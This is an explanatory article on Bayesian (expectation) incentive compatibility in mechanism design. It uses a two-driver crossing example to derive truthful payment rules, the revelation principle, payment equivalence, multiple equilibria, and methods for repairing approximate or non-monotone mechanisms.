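# Expectation incentive compatibility: payment rules under which honest reports pay best on average

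## Private values, reports and payments: the basic problem

Some decisions depend on things people know about themselves that nobody else can check. A rule for making such decisions is expectation incentive compatible if each person does best on average by telling the truth, provided everyone else does too. Economists more often call this Bayesian incentive compatibility, because it uses probabilities to describe each person's uncertainty about the others. It is a central idea in mechanism design, the part of economics that works out which rules will produce a desired result when people look after their own interests. The problem of getting honest reports arises in auctions, tolls and votes on public works.

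A small example shows most of the problem. Two drivers reach opposite ends of a one-lane crossing at the same moment. One goes first and loses no time, and the other waits one minute. Each driver has a cost per minute of waiting, which is the amount of money that would just make up for the lost minute, and nobody else knows it. The cost might be close to zero for someone out on a Sunday drive and high for someone late for a job interview. Suppose each driver's cost is equally likely to be any value between $0 and $1, and one driver's cost gives no information about the other's.

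The driver in the greater hurry should go first. If the two toss a coin, the minute of waiting costs half a dollar on average. If the driver with the higher cost always goes first, the cost of waiting is the lower of two random draws, which averages a third of a dollar. Finding out which driver has the higher cost would therefore save an average of a sixth of a dollar per meeting.

Drivers will exaggerate their waiting costs unless something makes a high claim expensive. Suppose a traffic officer asks both drivers for their cost and lets whoever names the larger number go first. Against an honest opponent, a driver whose true cost is θ and who names r has to wait with probability 1 − r, and loses θ(1 − r) on average. For any θ above zero, that loss shrinks as r grows. Both drivers therefore say 1, the officer tosses a coin, and the average cost is back at 1/2.

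### The parts of the model

In economics, a person's *type* is what they alone know about their own preferences. Here it is the driver's cost per minute, θ. The driver's *report*, r, is the cost they tell the officer, which may or may not equal θ. A *decision rule* turns the reports into an outcome (who goes first), and a *payment rule* turns them into a payment p from each driver, which is negative if the driver receives money. Together the two rules form a *mechanism*. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) set out the problem this way in *Incentives and Incomplete Information*, with one function from reports to outcomes and another from reports to transfers.

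They also assume that utility is the value of the outcome minus the money paid, which economists call *quasi-linear* utility. For a driver who waits W minutes and pays p, utility is −θW − p. Under this assumption, a dollar counts the same whoever holds it and however much they already have, people care about average sums and not about risk, and a designer can move money between people without changing which outcome has the greatest total value. Value is also measured by willingness to pay, so a rich driver's mild impatience can outrank a poor driver's real need. This is probably harmless for one minute at a crossing, but much less safe for decisions that take a large share of someone's income.

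A driver choosing a report wants to know what the other driver will probably report. That depends on what the other driver expects the first to report, which depends on what the other thinks the first expects, and so on without end. The game theorist John Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed this regress for the slow progress of the theory of games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. He proposed a model in which each player is drawn at random from a population containing many types, according to a probability distribution that every player knows, and then learns only their own type. This shared distribution is called the *common prior*. At the crossing, each driver's type is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, and the designer knows this too. Harsanyi acknowledged that some sets of beliefs fit no common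 prior, and he limited the basic model to those that do.

The prior lets us predict behaviour. Suppose the officer charges the driver who goes first a toll equal to that driver's own report, and the money goes to the highway authority. Compared with waiting for certain, a driver of type θ who reports r against an honest opponent expects to gain r(θ − r), which is the probability of going first multiplied by the value of the minute saved less the toll. This gain is largest at r = θ/2, so the driver does best by reporting half the true cost. The opponent has the same reason to under-report. If the opponent also reports half the true cost, a report of r wins with probability 2r, the expected gain is 2r(θ − r), and the best report is still θ/2. Each driver's plan is then the best answer to the other's, for every type that the driver might turn out to be. A set of plans with this property is a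 *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*. Vickrey (1961), in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, found the same pattern in auctions where the winner pays their own bid. With N bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, each bids the fraction (N − 1)/N of their true value.

A person's expected utility depends on what they know when the average is taken. Economists distinguish three stages: *ex ante*, before anyone knows even their own type; *interim*, when each person knows only their own type; and *ex post*, when everyone's type is known. Suppose a driver goes first whenever their cost is the higher of the two. Ex ante, the driver expects to wait half a minute. After learning that their own cost is 0.8, they expect to wait 0.2 of a minute, because one opponent in five has a higher cost. Ex post, they wait either a full minute or not at all. Drivers choose their reports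 at the interim stage, so incentives to lie have to be judged there. Truthfulness in expectation therefore means that the true report gives every type the highest interim expected utility.

### Four aims that conflict

A designer may want a mechanism to have four properties. The first is efficient decisions, meaning those with the greatest total value to the people concerned, not counting payments. The second is truthful reports. The third is budget balance, meaning that payments sum to zero whatever people report, so no money enters or leaves the group. The fourth is voluntary participation, meaning that no type expects to do worse by taking part than by staying out.

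A trading plan cannot always be efficient, balance its payments, protect both traders from loss and make honesty pay best. Myerson (2007) gives an example in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20. All the combinations are equally likely, and each trader knows only their own value. A mediator proposes a sale whenever the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's, at the price halfway between the two. If both traders are honest, this plan is efficient, the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, and neither ever loses by it. But if the buyer is honest, a seller who values the object at $0 does better by lying. Reporting $0 brings a price of $10 or $50 with equal chances, an average of $30, while reporting $80 loses the sale half the time and brings $90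 the other half, an average of $45.

Myerson then looks for the plan with the most trade that keeps both traders honest and willing to take part. When exactly one trader is eager, the sale can go through only five times in six, at a price that leaves the reluctant trader with no gain. An eager trader now expects to gain $33.33 whether honest or lying, and so has no reason to lie. The plan is inefficient, because in one meeting out of twelve a deal that would have benefited both sides does not happen.

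### The revelation principle

By the *revelation principle*, whatever an equilibrium of any mechanism achieves can also be achieved by a mechanism that simply asks people for their types and in which telling the truth is an equilibrium. So to find out whether another procedure, such as several rounds of offers or sealed bids opened in a particular order, could do what the mediator's plan cannot, we only need to consider mechanisms of this kind.

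The proof starts from an equilibrium of any mechanism, with any kind of message. Let m(θ) be the message that a person of type θ sends in that equilibrium. In a new mechanism, the designer asks only for each person's type and treats a report r as the old mechanism would have treated the message m(r). If everyone else reports truthfully, a person of type θ can gain by reporting r only if they could have gained under the old mechanism by sending m(r) instead of m(θ) while everyone else kept to their equilibrium messages. No such gain existed, because m(θ) was an equilibrium message. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium of the new mechanism, and every combination of types leads to the same outcome and payments as before. In effect, the designer now does each person's strategic shading for them, so they have no reason to misreport.

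When the driver who goes first at the crossing pays a toll equal to their own report, each driver reports half of their true cost. The officer can get honest reports by charging that driver half of the report instead. A driver of type θ who reports r against an honest opponent then expects to gain r(θ − r/2), which is largest at r = θ. The higher type still goes first and pays the same toll as before.

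Because of the revelation principle, a designer who wants the best mechanism for some purpose need only look among those that ask people for their types and satisfy the inequalities that make truthful reporting optimal. The designer can then convert the best one into something that looks like a real auction or toll. The principle is at least as useful for negative results, because if no truthful mechanism of this kind can reach a goal, no institution can reach it in equilibrium. This is why no way of bargaining could avoid the lost deals in Myerson's example.

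The principle matches one equilibrium of one mechanism with one equilibrium of another, and a mechanism may have others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007) describes double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both submit prices, as tending to have many equilibria, some with very little trade. After the translation, the designer, rather than the drivers, must also know how costs are distributed. Charging half the report is right only because both costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With another distribution, the officer would need to know and use another formula.

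This kind of truth-telling can also fail when one person learns the other's report, because honesty is guaranteed to be best only on average over what the other might report. A driver with a cost of 0.8 who reports honestly and goes first pays 0.4. If that driver overhears the opponent reporting 0.2, a report slightly above 0.2 still wins and lowers the payment to about 0.1. Myerson notes the same weakness in his trading plan, which depends on the two traders speaking to the mediator separately.

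Honest reports and efficient decisions also don't guarantee that the drivers are better off. Under the half-report toll, the tolls average 1/3 per meeting, twice the 1/6 that the better ordering saves compared with a coin toss. Every type strictly between 0 and 1 would prefer a free coin toss. Handing the toll to the driver who waits would balance the budget, since no money would leave the crossing, but honesty would no longer be optimal. Because the driver who waits is now paid, the best report against an honest opponent drops to two-thirds of the true cost.

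### Where the theory came from

Economists long assumed that people would misreport. In 1954 Paul Samuelson wrote that, for public goods such as clean air or national defence, it is in each person's selfish interest "to give false signals". He conjectured that no arrangement could supply such goods efficiently.

Vickrey gave the first constructive answer in the 1961 paper that also contains his analysis of auctions. He imagined a public marketing agency that buys a commodity from sellers, sells it to buyers, and needs honest supply and demand schedules from both. He devised payments under which a misreport could bring a loss but never a gain. The scheme's "basic drawback", as he called it, was that the agency would pay out more than it took in. Since public funds are costly to raise, Vickrey doubted that anyone could ever justify carrying out the scheme in full.

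Harsanyi's papers of 1967–68 supplied the language of types and priors. Leonid Hurwicz described economic institutions as systems of messages in 1960 and introduced the term "incentive compatibility" in 1972. His version required that telling the truth be each person's best choice whatever the others did, according to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the prize he shared with Eric Maskin and Myerson. He proved that in a standard exchange economy no mechanism could meet this requirement while also leaving every participant at least as well off as before and always reaching an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else.

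Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 showed that, with quasi-linear utility, there are payments that make truth the best choice regardless of what others report and that lead to efficient decisions. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, state the underlying principle as charging each person the cost that their choice imposes on everybody else. Like Vickrey's, these payments generally left a surplus or a deficit that an outsider had to absorb. By the late 1970s there were enough negative results that Ledyard (1978), in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, described them as leading to the conjecture that hardly any mechanism for group decisions could be both efficient and compatible with individual incentives.

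In results published in 1979, Kenneth Arrow and, independently, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet required only that honest reporting be best *on average*, given what each person believes about the others. This weaker requirement allows payments that charge people for the average harm their reports do to others and still sum to zero. Arrow, whom Pratt and Zeckhauser quote, said that the approach "achieves efficiency and avoids the waste of resources in the incentive payments", but admitted in the same passage that it needs stronger assumptions about what people expect of each other. Some people may also prefer to stay out once they know their own type, so in general a designer who relies on such payments must be able to make participation compulsory.

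## What truthfulness in expectation requires

Suppose the drivers at the crossing adopt a new rule. The driver with the higher report still goes first, but each driver now pays the other half the square of their own report, which is the average cost of delay that the report imposes on the other. A driver of type θ who reports r to an honest opponent waits with probability 1 − r, pays r²/2 for certain, and receives half the square of the opponent's report, which averages 1/6. The driver's expected utility is

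−θ(1 − r) − r²/2 + 1/6.

The expected payoff rises with r while r is below θ and falls after that, so every type does best by reporting the truth. Small lies lose little, because reporting r instead of θ lowers the payoff by (θ − r)²/2 on average. A driver whose report is off by ten cents loses an average of half a cent.

The general condition has the same shape. For agent i, let θ₋ᵢ stand for everyone else's types, d for the decision rule, pᵢ for the payment that i makes, and vᵢ(x, θᵢ) for the value that type θᵢ puts on outcome x. The mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if, for every agent i, every true type θᵢ and every report r,

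E[vᵢ(d(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − pᵢ(θᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ] ≥ E[vᵢ(d(r, θ₋ᵢ), θᵢ) − pᵢ(r, θ₋ᵢ) | θᵢ].

The left side is the interim expected utility of an honest agent, and the right side is that of the same agent posing as type r. The lie changes the outcome and the payment but not the agent's preferences, so the value on the right still depends on θᵢ. An agent with ten possible types faces ninety of these inequalities, one for each combination of a true type and a false report.

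### What the average covers

The expectation is over the other agents' types, using the probabilities that type θᵢ assigns to them. At the crossing, those probabilities are the same for every driver. When types are correlated, as when two drivers are caught in the same storm, a hurried driver has reason to expect a hurried opponent, and the inequality for each type uses that type's own beliefs. If the mechanism is randomized, the expectation is also over its random choices, as in the definition for auctions in *Optimal Auctions via the Multiplicative Weight Method* (Bhalgat, Gollapudi and Munagala, 2018).

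The average also assumes that the others tell the truth. Under the half-square rule, a driver of type 0.2 facing an opponent who reports half their cost does best to report 0.4. The probabilities must be right too, as with the half-report toll. Agents must also be indifferent to risk. Even a mildly risk-averse driver does better to overstate a little, because a higher report adds a small certain payment but lowers the chance of a costly wait.

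### Regret, and truth whatever the others report

A driver of type 0.48 meets an opponent who has reported 0.50. If the driver reports honestly, they wait at a cost of 48 cents, pay 11.5 cents and receive 12.5 cents, for a net loss of 47 cents. If they report 0.51, they go first, pay 13 cents and receive the same 12.5 cents, for a net loss of about half a cent. A driver who knew the opponent's report would therefore gain about 46.5 cents by lying.

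An agent's *ex post regret* is the most it could have gained from a different report, given everybody's types (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020, *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss*). Under the half-square rule, a driver's regret averaged over all possible pairs of costs is 23/120 of a dollar, or about 19 cents. That is more than the roughly 17 cents that the two drivers save by getting the order right.

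*Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility* rules out regret by requiring the truth to be the best report whatever the others report. The inequality must therefore hold for each θ₋ᵢ, not just on average. The crossing meets this condition if the driver who goes first pays the highway authority a toll equal to the *other* driver's report. A driver of type 0.48 could then get ahead of one of type 0.50 only by paying 50 cents to save 48. As with the half-report toll, the drawback is that the drivers lose the money.

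D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet examined how much weaker the Bayesian condition is than dominance by considering what agents know about each other. Under what they call *complete ignorance*, an agent knows which types the others might have but attaches no probabilities to them. Honest reporting must then be the best reply to honest opponents for every combination of types. They proved that this is equivalent to dominance when each person's value depends only on their own type. Honest opponents' reports range over every possible type, so a condition that holds for all their types also holds for all their reports.

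The alternative is the *Bayesian* assumption, under which everyone also knows which beliefs go with which type. Their companion paper, *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, adds the case of complete information, in which the agents know one another's types and only the central agency has to rely on reports. Averaging over beliefs makes the designer's task easier only if agents expect each other to be honest. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that requiring truth to be best on average against *any* plan the others might follow, honest or not, again amounts to dominance, because the others might plan to send the same report whatever their type, and averaging over their types then changes nothing.

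A related condition, *ex post incentive compatibility*, requires honesty to be best once all the types are known, provided that the others are honest. With private values it is equivalent to dominance, as the complete-ignorance argument shows, but the two differ when one person's information bears on another's value. *A Dynamic Non-direct Implementation Mechanism for Interdependent Value Problems* (McLean and Postlewaite, 2015) describes three bidders for one object, each with a private clue about how much it is worth to all of them. Even if the winner pays only the second-highest value, a bidder with a favourable clue may report an unfavourable one, because this lowers everyone's estimate and therefore the price.

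An agent may have a hint about the others' types without knowing them exactly. Yan (2024), in *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design*, proved that such hints can only make truthful reporting harder to sustain. The inequality for an agent without a hint is a weighted average of the inequalities for an agent who has received each possible hint. If all of those hold, so does the average, but the average can hold when some of them fail. At the crossing, a driver of type 0.6 who learns only that the other's cost is above half a dollar does best to report 1, which gains 16 cents over reporting truthfully. If the driver learns instead that the other's cost is below half a dollar, the best report is 0.5, which is enough to go first for certain at a lower payment.

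### Averages over the mechanism's own coin tosses

Computer scientists use "truthful in expectation" differently, for mechanisms that make random choices. The average is taken only over those random choices, and telling the truth must be best on that average whatever the others report. The condition is therefore a form of dominance and doesn't require a prior.

Suppose the officer at the crossing has a spinner. A driver who reports r against a report of s goes first with probability (1 + r − s)/2, and each driver pays the other a quarter of the square of their own report. The expected utility of a type θ is −θ(1 − r + s)/2 − r²/4 + s²/4. Its slope in r is (θ − r)/2, so the best report is r = θ whatever s is, and a driver gains nothing by overhearing the other's report. A driver who knew where the spinner would stop could still gain by reporting just enough to go first. Mechanisms in which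 truthful reporting is optimal even with this knowledge are called *universally truthful*.

The payments under the spinner also sum to zero, but the driver in less of a hurry sometimes goes first. Waiting costs 5/12 of a dollar on average, compared with 1/2 under a coin toss and 1/3 when the driver with the higher cost always goes first, so the spinner achieves half of the possible saving.

### Lies that gain only a little

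Designers often settle for *ε-Bayesian incentive compatibility*, an approximate condition under which no type can gain more than ε on average by lying. Mechanisms of this kind come mostly from computation. Conitzer and colleagues explain that a program may work on a coarse grid of types or learn a payment rule from a finite sample, so the result is only roughly truthful over the full range of types.

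The most profitable lie can be large even when it gains little. Suppose the officer gets the half-square rule slightly wrong and has each driver pay 0.45r² instead of 0.5r². A driver facing an honest opponent gains less than half a cent from any misreport, yet for every type up to 0.9 the best report is a ninth above the true cost. Economists disagree about whether people bother to tell such lies. Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone who takes part repeatedly may find a reliable way to profit, and that the mechanism's other good properties can fail once people respond strategically.

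The approximate condition also depends on whether gains from lying are averaged over an agent's own types. In the exact case, it makes no difference whether the designer requires truth to be best for each type or only on average. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (2026) argues that if a group of types with positive probability could gain by lying, the agent could raise the average by planning to lie for only those types. With a tolerance, the two requirements differ. If one driver in a hundred could gain 50 cents by lying and the rest nothing, the average gain is half a cent, so the rule would meet a one-cent tolerance on average but not for every type.

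A stricter approximation limits the average *ex post* regret to ε. With ε = 0, this is essentially dominant-strategy truthfulness. The half-square rule satisfies the Bayesian approximation with ε = 0, but it satisfies the regret approximation only when ε is at least about 0.19.

Approximately truthful mechanisms can be made exactly truthful. Conitzer and colleagues link each type to the types whose treatment it would prefer, then alternately rotate treatments among types and lower payments until nobody gains by posing as another type. For independent types, the new mechanism produces at least as much total value as the original, and revenue falls by at most ε times the total number of possible types across all agents. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) gives a method that also loses only negligible revenue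 and, for a broad class of problems, needs only samples from the distribution of types. Both results measure the original mechanism as if people had reported honestly to it, which favors the original in the comparison.

### Other equilibria

Bayesian incentive compatibility makes honesty one equilibrium, but there may be others. Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, stress that the condition does not restrict what people want to do when others are lying. In an example of Yan's, a company's board pays two analysts only if their reports on demand agree. Their private signals tend to match, so honesty is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for both always to report high demand, or for both always to report the opposite of their signals.

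The toll equal to the other driver's report has the same defect, even though it makes truth a dominant strategy. Suppose the northbound driver always reports 1 and the southbound driver always reports 0. The northbound driver goes first and pays nothing. The southbound driver would have to pay a dollar to go first, which is at least as much as the minute is worth, so neither driver has a reason to change. The average cost of waiting is again half a dollar.

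The half-square rule does better here. Consider any equilibrium in which reports rise smoothly with costs, and let a(r) and b(r) be the northbound and southbound types who report r. A northbound driver who reports r goes first with probability b(r), so at the best report the gain from a slight increase, a·b′, equals the extra payment, r. Similarly, b·a′ = r for the southbound driver. So a′/a = b′/b, which means the ratio of a to b is constant. Neither driver will report more than it takes to beat the other's highest report, so both have the same highest report. There a = b = 1, so the ratio is 1. Then a·a′ = r, which gives a² = r² plus a constant. The constant must be zero, since otherwise a range of types would report 0 and any of them could beat the rest by reporting slightly more. So a(r) = b(r) = r, and both drivers report their true costs.

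The northbound driver's trick also depends on the decision being all or nothing. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet considered decisions that vary smoothly, such as how much to spend on a shared road, under payments that make truthful reporting dominant and decisions efficient. They looked at reporting plans that remain an equilibrium whatever the agents' types. All such plans lead to the efficient decision, even if the reports are dishonest. Each agent in effect chooses the decision that maximises their own true value plus the others' reported values, so everyone's reported marginal value equals their true one at the chosen decision.

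People may not report honestly even when honest reporting is an equilibrium. McLean and Postlewaite describe a 1986 example by Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler in which an untruthful equilibrium leaves everyone with private information strictly better off than the truthful one, so those people would have every reason to find it.

*Partial implementation* requires only that honest reporting be an equilibrium. *Full implementation* requires every equilibrium to produce the desired outcome, and it usually needs messages beyond a report of one's type. Palfrey and Srivastava give a simple example with two traders, one of whom has two possible types. One of these types is indifferent between telling the truth and lying, which the inequality allows, so there is an equilibrium in which that type always lies and the other trader is worse off. Giving the other trader an extra message that swaps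 the two allocations removes the bad outcome, because that trader would use it if the lying continued.

The extra message must be worth sending when others lie and not worth sending when they are honest. *Bayesian monotonicity* states this in general. For every pattern of lies that would change the outcome, some agent must be able to propose an alternative that at least one of their types would prefer if the others were lying in that way, and that none of their types would prefer if the others were honest. Postlewaite and Schmeidler introduced the condition, and Jackson (1991), in *Bayesian Implementation*, settled how far it goes. In economic settings with at least three people, a mechanism whose equilibria are exactly the desired outcomes exists if and only if incentive compatibility, Bayesian monotonicity and a technical closure condition all hold. (Two drivers at a crossing are too few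 for the theorem.)

Here a hint about others can help the designer. In Yan's example the company invests if both analysts report high demand and leaves the market if both report low. The chief executive, who always prefers investing, may propose swapping those two decisions. If she has reason to think that two high signals are more likely than two low ones, the swap hurts her when the analysts are honest and benefits her when they always report the opposite of their signals. She therefore proposes it only in the second case, which rules out the lying equilibrium. Without the hint, nobody in the example can credibly object to that equilibrium.

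Some reasonable rules fail the monotonicity test. Palfrey and Srivastava consider three voters who choose between *a* and *b* by majority, where each independently prefers *b* with a probability of, say, 0.8. Honest voting is a dominant strategy, but it is also an equilibrium for everyone to vote for *b* regardless of preference, because no single vote changes the result. To rule out this second equilibrium, a voter who prefers *a* would need a message that produces *a* when the other two both report *b*. But the other two honestly prefer *b* 64 per cent of the time, so a voter who prefers *a* would also send that message when the others are honest, and get *a* at least 64 per cent of the time instead of 36. Extra messages therefore cannot remove the second equilibrium without also breaking the honest one.

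They solve this by assuming that nobody uses a weakly dominated strategy, meaning one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. Voting for *b* when you prefer *a* is such a strategy, and so is the southbound driver's report of 0. With private values, at least three people and some mild conditions on preferences, any incentive-compatible rule can then be the only equilibrium outcome of some mechanism. The assumption about behaviour seems mild, but the mechanism looks too complicated for a traffic officer to run. Each person sends a type, a second report about their own type or someone else's, a number for breaking ties and a requested outcome. The numbers come from a range with no largest member, so any positive number is inferior to a larger one and no equilibrium can use a positive number. The result also largely fails when one person's information affects how others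 value the outcomes.

Designers face weaker requirements if they will accept outcomes very close to the ones they want. *Virtual Bayesian Implementation* (Duggan, 1997) finds that incentive compatibility is then necessary and, together with one further condition that nearly always holds, sufficient.

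## Deriving the payments from the decision rule

An officer who wants honest reports and the right order at the crossing has almost no choice but to use the half-square payment. Once a decision rule settles how long each type expects to wait, truthfulness determines each type's average payment, apart from a constant. Myerson proved this for auctions in 1981, with the probability of winning in place of the wait. Gershkov and Schweinzer (2006) state the version for people with private waiting costs in *When queueing is better than push and shove*. They omit the proof as standard, and it needs only two inequalities and a sum.

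### The formula and its proof

Suppose that types are independent and the other driver is honest. A report r then matters to the driver who makes it only through the expected wait W(r) and the expected payment P(r). A driver of type θ who reports r expects a utility of −θW(r) − P(r). The mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if and only if W never rises as the type rises and, for every θ,

P(θ) = P(0) − ∫ s dW(s), with the integral running from 0 to θ.

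The integral adds up the changes in the expected wait W between type 0 and type θ, each multiplied by the type s at which it happens. W falls as the type rises, so these changes are negative, and the minus sign makes the payment rise with the type.

To see that truthfulness requires both conditions, take a lower type a and a higher type b. Neither may gain by posing as the other:

−aW(a) − P(a) ≥ −aW(b) − P(b)

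−bW(b) − P(b) ≥ −bW(a) − P(a)

When we add the two lines, the payments cancel and leave (b − a)(W(a) − W(b)) ≥ 0. Since b is larger than a, W(b) cannot be larger than W(a), which is the first condition. Taken separately, the two lines put bounds on the difference in payments:

a[W(a) − W(b)] ≤ P(b) − P(a) ≤ b[W(a) − W(b)].

At the crossing, type 0.5 expects to wait 0.5 minutes and type 0.6 expects to wait 0.4 minutes. The 0.1-minute difference is worth 5 cents to the lower type and 6 cents to the higher. If the higher type paid less than 5 cents extra, the lower type would pose as the higher. If it paid more than 6 cents extra, the higher type would pose as the lower. Under the half-square rule, the higher type pays 5.5 cents extra.

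We can divide the range from 0 to θ into many steps of equal width and apply the bounds to each. Adding them up gives a lower and an upper total, and P(θ) − P(0) lies between the two. The totals differ by the width of one step times the whole fall in W, so they converge to the same number as the steps get finer. That number is −∫ s dW(s), which gives the payment formula.

For the other direction, suppose that both conditions hold and a driver of type θ considers a higher report r. The lie shortens the expected wait, and the driver values each minute saved at θ. The formula prices each bit of the reduction at the type s where it occurs. Since s lies between θ and r, the driver pays at least as much for each bit as it is worth to them. A lower report doesn't help either, because the driver gives up reductions priced at most θ per minute. The argument needs W never to rise, since otherwise some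 of the "reductions" would be increases.

In the running example, W(θ) = 1 − θ, so the formula gives P(θ) = P(0) + θ²/2, where P(0) = −1/6 under the half-square rule. For the spinner, which sends the more hurried driver first only some of the time, W(θ) = 3/4 − θ/2, and the formula gives the quarter-square payment.

The factor of one half comes from the uniform distribution. If a share F(s) of drivers have costs below s, then W(θ) = 1 − F(θ), and the payment exceeds P(0) by the average delay cost that a driver of type θ imposes by going first. In an efficiently ordered queue of n people, Gershkov and Schweinzer find an expected wait of n − (n − 1)F(θ) periods, including the person's own period of service, so this charge is n − 1 times as large.

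Putting the payment formula into the utility gives U(θ) = U(0) − ∫₀^θ W(s) ds. The decision rule therefore also fixes how much better off one type is than another. A driver whose cost is a cent per minute higher is worse off by about W(θ) cents.

### Payment equivalence

If two truthful rules give every type the same expected wait, their expected payments are the same up to a constant. This result is called payment equivalence, or *revenue equivalence* in auctions, and it holds even when the individual payments differ. Under the half-report toll, a driver of type 0.8 pays 40 cents when going first, which happens four times in five, so the average payment is 32 cents. If the toll is the other driver's report, the same driver pays between 0 and 80 cents when going first, and the overall average is again 32 cents. Under the half-square rule, the driver pays 32 cents every time and gets back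 about 17 cents on average.

If type 0 pays nothing, the highway authority therefore collects an average of a third of a dollar per meeting under any truthful rule that always sends the more hurried driver first. To collect more, it must either change who goes first or raise P(0), which makes every type worse off by the same amount.

Sellers take the second course when they set a reserve price, below which they refuse to sell. In *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms*, Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026) recall that in the standard symmetric case Myerson's revenue-maximising auction charges the winner the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is greater. With two bidders whose values are uniform from 0 to 1, a reserve of 1/2 raises average revenue from 1/3 to 5/12 but leaves the object unsold a quarter of the time.

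Payment equivalence depends on the proof's assumptions. If types are correlated, the expected wait depends on a driver's true type as well as on the report, and the two inequalities no longer cancel. The types must also fill an interval. Suppose that every driver's cost is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability, and that a coin toss settles ties. The expected waits are then three-quarters and one-quarter of a minute, and the higher type may pay anywhere from 10 to 40 cents more than the lower, because there are no types in between to narrow that range.

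### Decision rules that are not monotone

Many decisions are too hard to optimise. With hundreds of trains at a junction, or thousands of customers who might join a network, finding the best outcome may take too long. Designers then use *approximation algorithms*, which quickly find an outcome whose value is within a known factor of the best. Hartline and Lucier (2009), in *Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, explain that these algorithms are generally not monotone, which means that a person who raises their report can get worse service.

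No payment rule can make drivers report truthfully to such a program. Suppose a faulty program sorts drivers into three classes, with costs below 1/3, from 1/3 to 2/3, and above 2/3. It sends the highest class first, then the lowest, then the middle, and tosses a coin between drivers in the same class. The expected waits are 1/2 of a minute for the lowest class, 5/6 for the middle and 1/6 for the highest. To stop a driver of type 0.5 from posing as type 0.2, the officer must charge type 0.2 at least 16.7 cents more than type 0.5. But the shorter wait is worth only 6.7 cents to a driver of type 0.2, who would then pose as type 0.5.

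Hartline and Lucier repair such programs by resampling. In this example, the officer replaces every report below 2/3 with a number drawn at random between 0 and 2/3, then runs the program. Everyone with a cost below 2/3 expects to wait 2/3 of a minute and everyone else 1/6, so the expected wait never rises with the type. Because the expected wait drops by half a minute at 2/3, the formula sets a flat charge of a third of a dollar for the highest class. The average cost of waiting falls from 42.6 cents to 38.9 cents per meeting, because resampling moves some of the delay from the middle class to the lowest.

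The officer could also have treated every report below 2/3 as, say, 0.3, but that would change the distribution of reports that the program and the other driver face. Redrawing from the prior leaves that distribution unchanged, so the designer can repair the rule for each agent separately without affecting anyone else on average.

The general way to find the intervals to redraw is to rank the types from lowest to highest and plot the total service that goes to the bottom share q of them. The rule is monotone when this curve is convex, meaning that it never bends downward. Redrawing within an interval replaces that stretch of the curve with a straight line. The intervals to redraw are those where the curve rises above its *convex hull*, the shape of a string pulled tight underneath it. Because the hull is never above the curve, redrawing can only shift service from lower types to higher ones,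 so total value cannot fall.

If the designer knows the program's average behaviour perfectly, this repair does not reduce expected total value. A *black-box reduction* does not have this knowledge. It can run the program on chosen inputs and draw sample types, but it cannot inspect how the program works. Hartline and Lucier's version groups types into narrow bands, estimates the service each band receives by running the program many times, and redraws types according to the estimates. Estimation errors leave small violations of monotonicity, which it removes by mixing in a little of a strongly monotone rule. The result is exactly Bayesian incentive compatible. When values lie between 0 and 1, its expected total value is at most ε below the original program's, and its running time grows only polynomially with the number of agents and with 1/ε.

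Hartline and Lucier use a shortcut from earlier work by Archer and colleagues to estimate the payments without calculating the expected service at every type below the reported one. In the auction form of the formula, someone with value v who wins with probability x(v) pays v·x(v) minus the integral of x from 0 to v. That integral equals v times the average chance of winning at a random report between 0 and v. It can therefore be estimated from a test run at one such report, as v if the person wins and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average, which is enough for people who don't mind risk. The calculation takes at most two extra runs per agent on average.

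After the repair, a program that was within a certain factor of the best outcome for every input may keep that factor only on average. The method also relies on the objective being a sum of the agents' values. Hartline and Lucier give an example where it fails for *makespan*, the time when the last of a set of jobs finishes.

When a service is expensive to provide, as with laying cable to each customer, the payments from a repaired program may also not cover the expense, even on average. Fu, Lucier and colleagues (2013) address this problem in *Cost-Recovering Bayesian Algorithmic Mechanism Design* by refusing service to anyone whose report falls below a threshold, which allows higher charges for everyone else. This raises the *social cost*, which is the expense of the service plus the value lost by people who go without. It rises by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of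 agents, or of the ratio between the highest and lowest positive values if that is smaller. They also prove that, in general, no Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism that covers its costs can avoid an increase of this order.

### Replacing truth on average with dominance

The payment formula also applies to dominant strategies, with the other agents' reports held fixed. For every set of reports by the others, the wait must then never rise with the agent's own report, and the constant P(0) may depend on the others' reports. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires this only on average over the others' reports. *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* (Manelli and Vincent, 2010) finds that this weaker requirement gains little in standard auctions, because for every Bayesian mechanism there is a dominant-strategy mechanism with the same interim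 probabilities of trade and the same interim expected payments.

Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013), in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation*, extended the result to group decisions among any finite number of alternatives. They assume risk-neutral agents whose types are private, independent and one-dimensional, and whose value for each alternative is linear in the type. Every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism then has a dominant-strategy counterpart that gives each type the same interim expected utility and produces the same expected total surplus. Total expected payments are therefore also the same.

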